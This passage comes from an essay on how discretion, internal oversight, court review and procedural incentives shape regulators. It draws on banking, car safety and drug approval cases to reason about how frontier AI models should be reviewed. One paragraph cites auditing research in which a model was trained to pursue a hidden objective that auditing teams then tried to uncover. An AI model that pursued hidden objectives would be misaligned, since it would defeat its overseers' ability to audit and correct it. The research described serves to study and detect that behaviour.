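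Autonomy alone reduced prices by about 9 percent without reducing quality. The savings were larger where the auditors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall and worked only where the auditors did not cause delays, presumably because a buyer who is waiting for approval can do little to earn a bonus.

The delegation model compares a biased official with a rule written by a well-meaning legislature, but in Punjab the alternative to the buyer's judgement was an auditor with motives of their own. If the official has a bias of 1, the overseer has a bias of 2 and both are equally well informed, moving the decision from the overseer to the official reduces the average loss by 3.

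But pens and paper are easy cases, because the researchers could compare prices for nearly identical goods and a bad purchase harmed nobody. The experiment was also too short to show whether buyers and suppliers would have learned to exploit the weaker controls over ten years.

### Northern Rock and the discretion that nobody used

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated banks in the 2000s partly through eleven broad principles, including requirements for adequate financial resources and adequate risk management. It also had many detailed rules, but it described its approach as "more principles-based" and expected boards and managers to work out how to meet the principles.

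Northern Rock had grown into the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender. According to a 2008 US embassy cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate*, it had funded this growth mainly with short-term loans from other financial institutions instead of deposits. That lending dried up in August 2007. The bank had to ask the Bank of England for help, depositors queued to withdraw their money, and the government nationalized it in February 2008.

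The FSA had the authority to ask how Northern Rock would survive if its lenders withdrew. Instead, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, an FSA panel put the bank under the lightest form of supervision about eighteen months before the crisis and extended the time between major reviews from two years to three. The bank looked healthier than many others because it was growing quickly and few of its borrowers had fallen behind on their payments.

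The FSA's internal auditors reviewed this record and published a summary in March 2008. *FSA Weak Report on Northern Rock* (2008) reported that supervisors had not pressed management about the weakness in the bank's business model as markets changed. Too few people worked on the bank, and line managers did not check the quality of their work. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reported that some key meetings also went unrecorded, which would have made the work hard to check. The FSA accepted the conclusions and acknowledged that its supervision had not been intense or rigorous enough to challenge the bank's board.

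It is less clear that principles-based regulation was the cause. Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision* records that the FSA's board still supported this approach after reading the review, and blamed the execution. Langton (2008), in *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, reported that Hector Sants, the chief executive, called the supervision unacceptable but said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome. A year later he was more sceptical of the approach, and said in a speech that principles do not work with people who have no principles.

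The board had a point, because precise rules failed as well. Northern Rock met the requirements for capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. In June 2007 the FSA allowed it to calculate its capital needs with its own models, and the bank responded by raising its dividend. But the danger was in its funding, which the capital rules did not cover. International regulators later agreed a rule that requires banks to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of severe withdrawals. Such a rule might have saved Northern Rock, but regulators learned what to require only from the crisis.

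A cruder rule, such as requiring the FSA to review every large bank once a year, would not have required such foresight. It would have prevented the FSA's panel from extending the interval between reviews to three years. Supervisors might still have asked the wrong questions, but they would have had more chances to notice how the bank was borrowing.

### Why discretion helped in some places and failed in others

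Information explains much of the difference. Gujarat's inspectors had clues about which plants were dirty, and California's officials could tell which polluters would be expensive to bring into compliance. The FSA could have acquired good information about Northern Rock, but its managers assigned too few people to do so.

The clues that officials follow also have to be reliable. A dirty factory often looks or smells dirty, so an inspector who follows appearances will usually find real violations. Northern Rock's rapid growth and low arrears made it look safe, so the FSA, which was free to choose where to look, directed its attention elsewhere. Random or compulsory checks are useful when the worst offender looks like the best firm, though they are wasteful when officials can recognize the worst offenders without them.

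Targeting also helps only when violations are concentrated. Suppose 100 plants emit 1,000 tonnes of pollution and an inspector can visit ten of them. If ten of the plants emit 80 tonnes each and the other 90 share the remaining 200, ten random visits will cover about 100 tonnes on average. An inspector who can identify five of the heavy polluters and chooses the other five visits at random from the remaining plants will cover more than 400 tonnes. If every plant emits ten tonnes, the inspector's skill makes no difference, because any ten visits cover 100 tonnes. Pollution in Gujarat was much closer to the concentrated case than to the even one.

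Overseers can improve an official's decisions or make them worse. Punjab's auditors slowed the buyers down, so reducing the auditors' power saved money. The FSA's line managers did too little to check its supervisors, and closer checks would probably have helped. In American banking, federal examiners partly checked state examiners, since each rating could be revised at the next examination. But this arrangement also had drawbacks. In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues warn that inconsistent oversight can delay corrective action and make banks' operations more variable.

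### From factories and banks to a few AI developers

The Gujarat result is a poor guide to which AI companies to inspect, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and an agency can examine them all. The agency still has to choose what to examine inside each company. A model has far more possible uses than any team can test, and serious dangers may be confined to a few of them. Evaluators who can follow up suspicious results will probably find more than evaluators who must work through a fixed list, provided that dangerous behaviour leaves clues. If a model appears safe because the tests miss the danger, the evaluators are in the same position as the FSA. It would be sensible to reserve some testing time for checks that aren't based on suspicion.

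Severe harms from AI are also too rare to support studies like these. Duflo and colleagues could measure pollution at hundreds of plants. If a severe incident followed one AI release in 100 under lenient reviewers and one in 200 under strict ones, a study would need about 4,700 releases under each kind of reviewer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. At 20 releases a year under each, that would take more than 200 years. The reviewers face the same problem. Unlike a factory inspector, who can return next month and take another sample, they almost never learn from outcomes whether an approval was a mistake.

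Researchers can study whether reviewers agree without waiting for a disaster. A comparison like the one of bank examiners needs only two teams that judge the same firm independently under the same rules. Two teams, perhaps one from the US center that tests frontier models and one from Britain's AI Security Institute, could rate the safeguards of the same model without seeing each other's conclusions. The two institutes have tested some models jointly, which saves work but makes each result less useful as a check on the other. If one team consistently gave more favourable ratings, that would reveal a difference in bias or skill. Agreement would be less informative, since both teams might rely on the same evidence from the developer.

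State examiners were lenient because they worried about local lending. National officials may similarly hesitate to delay a developer that brings investment and jobs or gives their country an advantage over a rival. Officials can have this bias without being corrupt or hoping for a job at the company, so rules against conflicts of interest would miss it. A second reviewer from outside the country might expose it.

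The results from Punjab give no general reason to free AI reviewers from their superiors, because autonomy would make review stricter only if the superiors care more about quick releases than the reviewers do. If the superiors are more cautious, autonomy would make review laxer. A wrong approval could also do far more harm than overpaying for office supplies, which strengthens the case for a second signature even if it causes delay. Punjab's fixed list of documents is easier to apply to AI review. A government could limit what superiors may demand before a reviewer starts testing or reports a danger, and still require their approval for a release.

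Northern Rock is a single case, so it can't show how often principles fail. But it resembles frontier AI more closely than the factories or nursing homes do. One large firm with a new business model was exposed to a rare and severe failure that its managers were better placed to understand than the regulator. The FSA also had legal powers over the bank that the US center lacks over developers. An AI agency with the same powers could repeat the FSA's mistake if a developer with a good reputation persuaded it to look less often. Lawmakers can make that harder by fixing a minimum frequency of review and requiring a written record of important meetings. They would also have to pay for enough staff to carry out the reviews, as the missed inspections in Gujarat show.

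## How does review by courts change what regulators do?

In the United States, a company can usually ask a court to cancel an agency's decision. Agency staff consider the possibility of a lawsuit long before anyone sues, and it affects whom the agency hires, what its staff write down, and whether it regulates a whole industry or acts against one company at a time.

### The questions a US court asks

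Suppose Congress created an AI agency, and the agency ordered a developer to withhold a new model because it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer sues, the court first checks whether it may hear the case. It then asks whether a statute gave the agency the power to issue this order, which the agency needs however strong its evidence of danger is.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency issuing a general regulation normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them before deciding. American lawyers call such a regulation a "rule" even if it is as vague as "adequate safeguards". An order against one company usually requires no public comments, though the company can normally expect notice and a chance to respond. The Act exempts military and foreign affairs from the comment procedure, which could matter for a body such as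 the NSA.

The court then examines the agency's reasons. The Act tells judges to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and since the 1970s they have often read these words strictly, an approach lawyers call *hard-look review*. Yackee and Yackee (2012) explain in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* that judges expect an agency to justify its decision in detail, defend any departure from its earlier decisions and consider alternatives. The best-known example is *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case. The Reagan administration had withdrawn a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, partly because carmakers planned to install belts that drivers could detach. The Court found the withdrawal arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

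Finally, the court looks for evidence in the record, the material the agency had when it decided. The agency generally can't justify a weak decision with tests it ran afterwards. If its evaluators became worried during conversations with the developer's engineers but nobody took notes, those conversations won't help it in court.

An agency that loses in court can usually try again with better reasons. In car regulation, a second attempt may still be useful two years later, but a frontier model may be obsolete by then, so the first ruling may settle the matter. A developer can also win its case after the model has lost most of its commercial value.

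Courts rarely examine a failure to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. People who only fear a product also often can't show the personal injury needed to sue. An official who can halt models therefore risks losing in court if they halt one, but rarely if they let one through, which pushes them towards false approval. Approval regulation has a similar imbalance, because a developer can challenge a refusal or an unreasonable delay more easily than an outsider can challenge an approval.

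### How the car-safety agency turned to recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the standard example of an agency that changed its methods after losing in court. Congress passed the law it enforces in 1966, mainly so that officials could set safety standards for all new cars, including standards that would make manufacturers develop new technology. The law also let officials order recalls of defective cars, but Congress expected little from that power. By the mid-1980s the agency was issuing few important standards and a great many recalls. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the law professor Jerry Mashaw and the lawyer David Harfst blamed the legal environment for the change, not pressure from the industry or a new view of the public interest.

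Mashaw and Harfst's 2017 paper, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, reports that the auto safety agency lost six of the ten cases about its standards that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable. The agency could rarely supply it, because few cars yet had the equipment it was trying to require, and manufacturers could sue before anyone had tried to comply.

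The most damaging defeat came in 1972, when Chrysler challenged a standard for airbags and other devices that protect people automatically. Coglianese (2013) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* that the court rejected most of the manufacturers' objections but sent the standard back because the agency had not adequately specified the crash-test dummies. The ruling left in place a device that prevented a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned the agency from requiring it.

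Recalls were much easier to defend in court. The agency had to show only that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed. It did not have to explain the failures or prove that anyone had been hurt. The number of recalled vehicles rose from about 15 million in 1966–70 to more than 39 million in 1976–80. But the safety benefits of recalls are uncertain. In a survey of 5,471 accidents that the agency published in 2008, the condition of the vehicle accounted for only 2.4 percent, and some of those cases involved worn parts or poor maintenance.

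An agency can make this choice without any loss of concern for safety. Suppose a standard would prevent harm worth 100 and cost 30 to prepare, while a recall would prevent harm worth 20 and cost 5. If nobody could sue, the standard would be worth 70 and the recall 15. If the standard has a 40 percent chance of surviving in court and the recall a 95 percent chance, their expected values are 10 and 14, so the agency prefers the recall. (The harms and costs are invented, while the 40 percent is the agency's record in those ten cases.)

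The defeats also shifted influence within the agency from safety engineers to lawyers and cost-benefit analysts, according to Mashaw and Harfst. The agency sent the head of its standards office, an enthusiast for new technology, to a remote research facility in Ohio and replaced him with a policy planner. By 1978, new internal procedures had put lawyers and analysts in charge of a slow, repetitive process meant to protect the agency from its overseers. When the agency became more active again in the 2000s, it mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already installing or planning to install, so they had little reason to sue.

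Coglianese disputes much of this history. He points out that the agency's safety regulations grew from 218 pages in 1976 to 572 in 2002, and their average annual cost per car, adjusted for inflation, rose from $268 in 1968–78 to $760 in 1991–2001. The recall figures include recalls that manufacturers started themselves. He thinks other causes are more plausible, including smaller budgets, weaker public support and the ordinary life cycle of a regulatory programme. By 1976 the agency had about 50 standards covering almost every part of a car, so it had fewer left to write.

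Mashaw and Harfst reply that page counts are a poor measure of what regulations achieve. They cite the agency's finding that about 98 percent of the cost of its standards for 2001 cars came from standards already in effect for 1974 cars or from later improvements to two of them. This is a good answer to the claim that the agency carried on as before, but it doesn't show that judges caused the change. Recalls had already more than doubled, to about 33 million, in 1971–75, and the first of the recall victories that Mashaw and Harfst list came in 1975. Congress and the White House were also discouraging new standards. The court defeats probably made the agency more cautious, but the history of one agency isn't enough to separate their effect from that of political pressure.

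An AI agency would face the same difficulty with evidence if it required a safeguard that no developer had yet used. It could more easily defend an order to withdraw a model that had already caused harm, or a regulation that copied what developers already do. But withdrawing a model would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

### Whether review slows every agency down

In 1992, the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that the problem went far beyond cars. In an article that Yackee and Yackee call the classic statement of the *ossification* thesis, he claimed that the process of writing federal regulations had become rigid. Agencies had to make a "Herculean effort" to assemble a record and written justification that would satisfy judges. McGarity expected them to regulate less, take longer, abandon more proposals and turn to less suitable methods. He also blamed Congress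 and the White House for adding analytical requirements. Another law professor, Richard Pierce, speculated that an agency would rarely bother to write a regulation that took five to ten years and had only an even chance of surviving in court.

The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and the law professor Jason Webb Yackee tested the thesis on the US Department of the Interior. They collected the regulations it proposed and issued under the comment procedure from 1950 to 1990 and compared those from before 1976 with those from after, when ossification had supposedly set in. If McGarity was right, the department should have issued fewer regulations, completed a smaller share of its proposals, taken longer and relied more on informal alternatives. The evidence for these effects was mixed and fairly weak. Agencies could still issue historically large numbers of regulations relatively quickly.

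Yackee and Yackee reached similar results in two other studies. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might even speed regulations up, although this effect weakened or reversed as a proposal aged. For *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), they surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies, who reported issuing numerous regulations. An article on the legal review site Jotwell cites a 2000 study by Bill Jordan of 71 cases in which courts could send regulations back. He concluded that review did not significantly impede the agencies in pursuing their policy goals.

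Pierce was not persuaded. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* quotes his argument that the people who know particular agencies best think the delays cause many serious problems. These experts may remember the worst cases better than the ordinary ones, but they may also know about regulations that an agency never proposed because it expected to lose in court. A count of published proposals misses those regulations.

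Long delays in a few important cases can also have little effect on the average. Suppose an agency takes one year to complete each of 95 routine regulations and two years to complete each of five contested ones, for an average of 1.05 years. If hard-look review lengthens only the contested cases, to six years each, the average rises to just 1.25 years. Yackee and Yackee accept that some regulations suffer unusual delays, but warn against treating them as typical. For frontier AI, the unusual cases are the relevant ones, because a requirement that could delay a model worth billions of dollars would probably attract a lawsuit, whereas most Interior Department regulations would not.

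Even at its ordinary speed, writing regulations may be too slow for AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of proposals to restrict dangerous models, Mark and Scher (2025) regard the constraints on writing regulations as the largest obstacle to approval regulation. A required test may go out of date before the agency finishes replacing it. Congress could let the agency set the main duties in a regulation and update the tests through a faster procedure, but it would have to say so clearly in the statute.

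### When judges see only part of the work

Judges can easily see whether an agency answered its critics and compiled a long record, but they are less able to tell whether its scientists analysed the data well. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) model this problem in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*. In their model, an agency decides whether to regulate and how much visible and hidden work to do. Both kinds of work improve the regulation, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. The court sees only the visible work, infers how much hidden work the agency did, and upholds the regulation if it expects the regulation to be at least as good as none.

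Suppose *v* units of visible work add 12*v* − *v*² points of quality, and *h* units of hidden work add 12*h* − *h*². The agency counts the effort as a loss of (*v* + *h*)²/2 points. (These formulas are simple examples of the model's more general ones.) If nobody reviews its decision, the agency does three units of each kind. Suppose instead that a court will strike down any decision with a quality below 57.5. To convince the court, the agency raises its visible work to 4.5 units. This makes its staff busier, so each unit of hidden work now carries a larger loss. The agency stops adding hidden work when another unit would lose as many points through effort as it adds in quality, which happens when *v* + *h* = 12 − 2*h*. With *v* at 4.5, *h* falls from 3 to 2.5.

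| | Visible work | Hidden work | Quality | Cost to agency | Quality minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 3 | 3 | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Court requires 57.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 57.5 | 24.5 | 33 |
| Same total, split evenly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 59.5 | 24.5 | 35 |

Review improves the regulation here because it makes the agency work harder. But splitting the same seven units of work evenly would have produced a better result. The agency can't do this because a court that saw only 3.5 units of work would assume that the agency had skimped on the rest.

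Review sometimes leads the agency not to regulate at all. If having no regulation is worth 34 points to the agency, it would regulate without review, because regulating would be worth 36, but not with review, which lowers that value to 33. Both the agency and the court would have preferred the evenly split version to no regulation, since it is worth 35 to the agency and exceeds the court's minimum.

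In the model, the agency also has a reason to be open, because it could satisfy the court with less effort if the court could see all its work. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore recommend giving overseers more expertise and making disclosure easier, instead of simply requiring it. An AI agency could automatically log its evaluators' tests, including the exploratory ones, and a court could appoint technical experts to read the logs. This would be harder when the government has classified the tests.

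Whether the public gains from review depends on what is wrong with the agency. If its officials share the public's goals but are lazy, the public loses little when review makes them work harder, and a court somewhat more sceptical of regulation than the public will get better work out of them. If the court is too sceptical, they stop regulating. If officials instead work hard but regulate more eagerly than the public would like, extra work on one regulation takes time from other useful tasks, and the regulation ends up only just good enough to satisfy the court. The public then gains from review only when it stops the regulation altogether.

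In this model the agency knows exactly what the court wants, so it never loses a case. The car-safety agency did not know this, and apparently had little reason to expect a judge to reject its standard over the dummies. Officials who can't predict a judge's objections may prepare for every possible one, which would waste more work than the model implies. The model also covers only decisions to regulate, so it leaves out officials who avoid court by letting a dangerous product through.

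### What review protects

A court can stop an official who punishes a company for its politics, favours its rival or makes things up. The company may not need to sue, because officials who expect to defend their decisions in court will avoid those they can't justify. In the delegation model, the prospect of review can reduce an official's bias *b*. This protection matters more when a few developers depend on the same government for contracts, permits and access to chips. In 2026 Anthropic, one of those developers, went to court over its disputes with the US government.

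Review also makes more information public. When an agency has to publish its proposal and respond to comments, the developer can correct the agency's errors, and rivals and outside researchers can point out what the developer left out. An agency that tests models under voluntary agreements has no comparable duty to show its evidence.

Companies and the public can rely more on a regulation if the next administration can't quietly drop it. After *State Farm*, the government could still withdraw the airbag requirement, but it had to give a good reason. This reduces the time-inconsistency problem, because a developer that installs expensive safeguards has less reason to fear that officials will later excuse a competitor from installing them. Officials find it harder to abandon a published regulation than an informal practice of judging each case, so on this point court review gives regulations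 an advantage over case-by-case orders.

### Recent decisions and the choice between regulations and orders

The Supreme Court has recently made it harder for agencies to claim broad powers, while telling judges to respect some of their technical judgements. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. An AI agency that stretched an old law to cover frontier models would therefore be taking a large risk, whether it issued a regulation or an order. But the Court accepted that Congress may leave a choice to an agency by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A new statute that requires an official to decide which safeguards are adequate could still give that official real discretion.

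*Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy* (2024) limits when agencies can impose fines without going to court. The commission had fined an investment adviser for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court ruled that he was entitled to a jury, so the commission had to seek such fines in federal court. The ruling would probably also apply to an AI agency that wanted to fine a developer for lying to investors about safety. It is less clear whether it applies to a fine for skipping a required test, because the Court did not overrule a 1977 decision that let a workplace-safety agency impose fines without a jury. An AI agency might respond by relying on orders that delay or restrict a model instead of fines. If it does want fines, it has a reason to write precise rules, because a jury can more easily decide whether a developer ran a listed test than whether its safeguards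 were "adequate".

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) requires judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what an environmental report should cover and how deeply. A federal board had approved a railway in Utah after preparing a report of more than 3,600 pages. The Supreme Court reversed a lower court that had faulted the board for not fully analysing the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. If judges treat AI evaluations similarly, an agency could defend its choice of tests without studying every remote consequence of a model, and its staff could spend less time on visible paperwork. However, the case concerned an environmental law that requires a report but does not dictate the final decision, so judges may be stricter about an order that stops a product.

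National Law Review's *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* (2026) discusses two 2026 decisions on questions that courts settle before they examine an agency's reasons. It also discusses *Trump v. Slaughter*, which let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court ruled 6–3 that a statute allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not allow him to impose tariffs. National Law Review reads the decision as also relying on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly grant any power of vast economic or political significance. A licensing system for all frontier models would be an obvious target for a challenge under that doctrine. An order against a single model might raise a smaller question, but the agency would still need a statute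 authorizing it. Mark and Scher argued in 2025 that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could license models.

*Mullins v. Doe* shows how far Congress can limit judicial review. The case concerned a law on temporary protection for foreign nationals, which bars judicial review of "any determination" to grant, extend or end that protection for a country. The Court held that the law also bars challenges to the procedures behind a determination, except on constitutional grounds. If an AI statute contained similar words, officials could issue quick orders with little fear of a lawsuit, and would have less reason to write regulations first. This would avoid the delay that court review causes, but the public would lose the protection it gives against arbitrary decisions. The review clauses in pending AI bills could therefore affect officials' behaviour as much as the powers the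 bills grant.

### Free speech and licences for models

A bar on review like the one in *Mullins* would still allow constitutional claims, so a developer could argue that a licence requirement violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a government ban on speech before it is published. But the developer would first have to show that releasing a model is speech.

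Cases about software give it some support. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program, which the government treated as a munition. He won in two courts, but the litigation ended without a binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), federal appeals courts held that code can both express ideas and perform a function. The government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

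Mark and Scher think that the training algorithms engineers write and discuss are probably protected, but that a model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, probably are not. People don't use weights to explain ideas to each other, so weights resemble the machine instructions that one court in Bernstein's case distinguished from readable code. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model as that person's own speech. This gives developers a serious counterargument, because if the purpose of the weights is to produce text, a court may find it hard to separate what the model does from what it expresses. A condition requiring a model to refuse certain biology questions also depends on the content of its answers.

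Mark and Scher believe that a licensing system with suitable procedures could survive even if courts find that model releases are speech. They are less optimistic about classifying AI research as secret, because the government would probably have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Older cases show what suitable procedures might be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a state film censor to decide quickly and to ensure a prompt ruling from a court. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), it struck down a law that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper racks on almost any ground. If requiring a licence for a model counts as restricting speech, an official could not refuse the licence just because the model seemed dangerous. The statute would need definite criteria and short deadlines, which would make AI licensing much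 more rule-based than *Loper Bright* alone requires.

### How EU courts review the Commission

A provider that the European Commission fines under the AI Act gets no jury, but can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The judges review technical judgements differently from fines. On a complex question, such as whether a model poses a systemic risk, they normally look for a clear error rather than substitute their own opinion. They also check that the facts are accurate and that the evidence is complete enough to support the conclusion, as the Court of Justice explained in a merger case, *Tetra Laval* (2005).

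This review can still be demanding. In 2022 the General Court cancelled a €1.06 billion competition fine against Intel because the Commission's economic analysis was incomplete, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024. Like an American agency, the Commission therefore has a strong reason to build a detailed record before it punishes anyone.

EU judges have full power to cancel, reduce or increase a fine, whereas an American court that finds an agency's reasons inadequate usually sends the decision back to the agency. The Commission is therefore less likely to have to start again because it misjudged the amount. This makes it more practical for the Commission to enforce a vague duty through fines than it would be for a US agency that had to persuade a jury.

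## When do officials pursue procedure instead of results?

Officials who expect a lawsuit document their decisions for the judge. They may put procedure first even when no court will review their decisions, because their superiors can count the steps they complete but usually can't tell whether those steps prevented any harm.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that when someone has several tasks and only some are easy to measure, rewarding the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others. For example, if teachers' pay depends on test scores, they have a reason to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

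In the simplest version of the model, workers care how much they work but not which task they do. Moving an hour from an unrewarded task to a rewarded one earns them more for the same effort, so even a small reward for one task draws all their effort away from the other. If they will do some work without a bonus, the employer may do best to pay a flat wage, even when one task is easy to measure.

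Officials who care about the result will resist this pull, but only up to a point. Suppose a reviewer has four days to examine an AI model. Spending *d* days running and documenting the required tests adds 10*d* − *d*² points of safety, and spending *p* days following up odd results adds 10*p* − *p*². A reviewer who cares only about safety spends two days on each, for a total of 32 points. If promotion depends on documentation, and each day of it is worth an extra 4 points to the reviewer, they will spend three days on documentation and one on odd results, and the safety total falls to 30. If each day is worth an extra 8 points, they will spend all four days on documentation, and the total falls to 24. A court that sees only part of an agency's work can cause a similar shift, but a manager who rewards documentation can cause it without any threat of a lawsuit.

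Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, with strong rewards only for the first. An AI regulator could have one team run the required tests and another investigate whatever looks suspicious, without judging the second team by how many reports it writes. The teams would still have to talk to each other, since an odd result in a routine test is often the best clue to a hidden problem.

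### Where AI review fits in Wilson's scheme

In his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe what the work achieves.

| | Results are visible | Results are hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is visible** | Production agency, such as a tax office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
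| **Work is hard to see** | Craft agency, such as an army at war | Coping agency, such as a school or a police patrol |

Managers in a procedural agency can't reward results they can't see, so they reward staff for following procedure. Wilson thought the legal constraints on public agencies made this worse, because an agency can't keep the money it saves, freely choose its staff and equipment, or set its own goals. A manager gains little from doing the job better but can get into serious trouble for breaking a procedure. Underbelly's *Wilson on Bureaucracy* (2013) quotes his remark that police chiefs rarely lose their jobs because crime has gone up, but can easily lose them if officers abuse a citizen or ignore a call for help. Wilson classed police patrols as coping work, so the pressure to follow procedure also exists outside procedural agencies. According to Law & Liberty, he also blamed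 vague or conflicting goals, which make it hard to identify the tasks that matter most.

Reviewing frontier models for severe risks is mainly procedural work. A manager can see which tests the reviewers ran and when they delivered their report, but disasters are too rare to show which reviewers were careful.

Evaluators' computers can log every question they ask a model and every answer it gives, so another evaluator can check the work much more easily than a police chief can check what happened on a patrol. A manager without technical training still can't easily judge whether the questions were clever, and to that extent the work could be seen as closer to coping.

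Managers can also see some results. Outsiders often find ways around a new model's refusals soon after its release, and a manager can compare these with what the reviewers predicted. Testing safeguards against ordinary misuse can therefore be a craft. A manager can't check a prediction about a rare catastrophe this way.

An agency can see more of its reviewers' results by planting problems for them to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. If an agency ran such exercises regularly, it could promote reviewers for finding problems instead of for completing forms. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a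 good score wouldn't guarantee that reviewers would catch a real danger.

### Drug approvals just before the deadline

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced no time limits on its reviews of new drugs. Congress then allowed it to charge manufacturers fees, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Since 1997 it has had six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others. Anyone can see a missed deadline, and Congress can punish it by cutting the agency's resources, whereas a poor decision may go unnoticed for years.

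*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines. The drugs approved then were more likely to have safety problems later, including market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the agency's advisory committees suggested that haste affected the last stage of a review, when officials discuss how to label a drug and manage its risks.

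The FDA disputed the data behind this work. An earlier study by Carpenter and two other researchers, published in March 2008, reported severe safety problems in 14 percent of drugs approved near the deadline and 3 percent of the others. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency said it couldn't reproduce these numbers, and one of its officials pointed out that it approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five severe warnings but said the agency's records had missed many as well. His revised rates were 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others.

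Those rates amount to about 13 troubled drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so correcting a few cases could change the comparison. If four of the 13 belonged in the second group, the rates would be about 11 and 7 percent. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, reanalysed the 2012 results with corrected data and other possible explanations for the safety problems, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli worked for the FDA, which had an interest in that finding, but the original researchers had already conceded some errors.

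Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, so they would reach the deadline more often and cause more safety problems later even if nobody rushed. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) provide evidence less open to this objection in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*. Regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, and those drugs are associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020) puts the share of drugs approved in the December surges at about 20 percent. A drug's difficulty does not depend on the holiday calendar, although the applications that officials push through in December may differ from those they leave until January.

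The evidence for bunching is therefore strong, and it probably harms safety, though how much is uncertain. Carpenter and colleagues note that deadlines could do more good than harm if patients get useful drugs sooner. For AI, the 30 days of early access in Executive Order 14409 could create similar pressure. Reviewers who find something odd on day 28 will have a report to finish, and their superiors will notice a late report more readily than a lead that wasn't followed up.

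### Unfixed problems at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after its customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full.

The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review the following month. Supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but were slow to make it fix them. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks, and six of the findings issued in November 2021 concerned how it managed its liquidity, the cash it could raise in an emergency. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement and had not finished it when the bank collapsed. Staff described pressure to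 meet a higher burden of proof, and the review criticized a consensus-driven culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence.

Managers can count the findings a supervisor writes. Forcing a bank to change its business is harder and can start a dispute that the supervisor might lose. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors recorded many of the problems they saw but did too little about them, whereas Northern Rock's supervisors had examined the bank too rarely.

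Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive approach under his predecessor. He had taken charge of supervision in 2022, so he had a reason to prefer that explanation. However, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also concluded that supervisors had failed to escalate their concerns in time.

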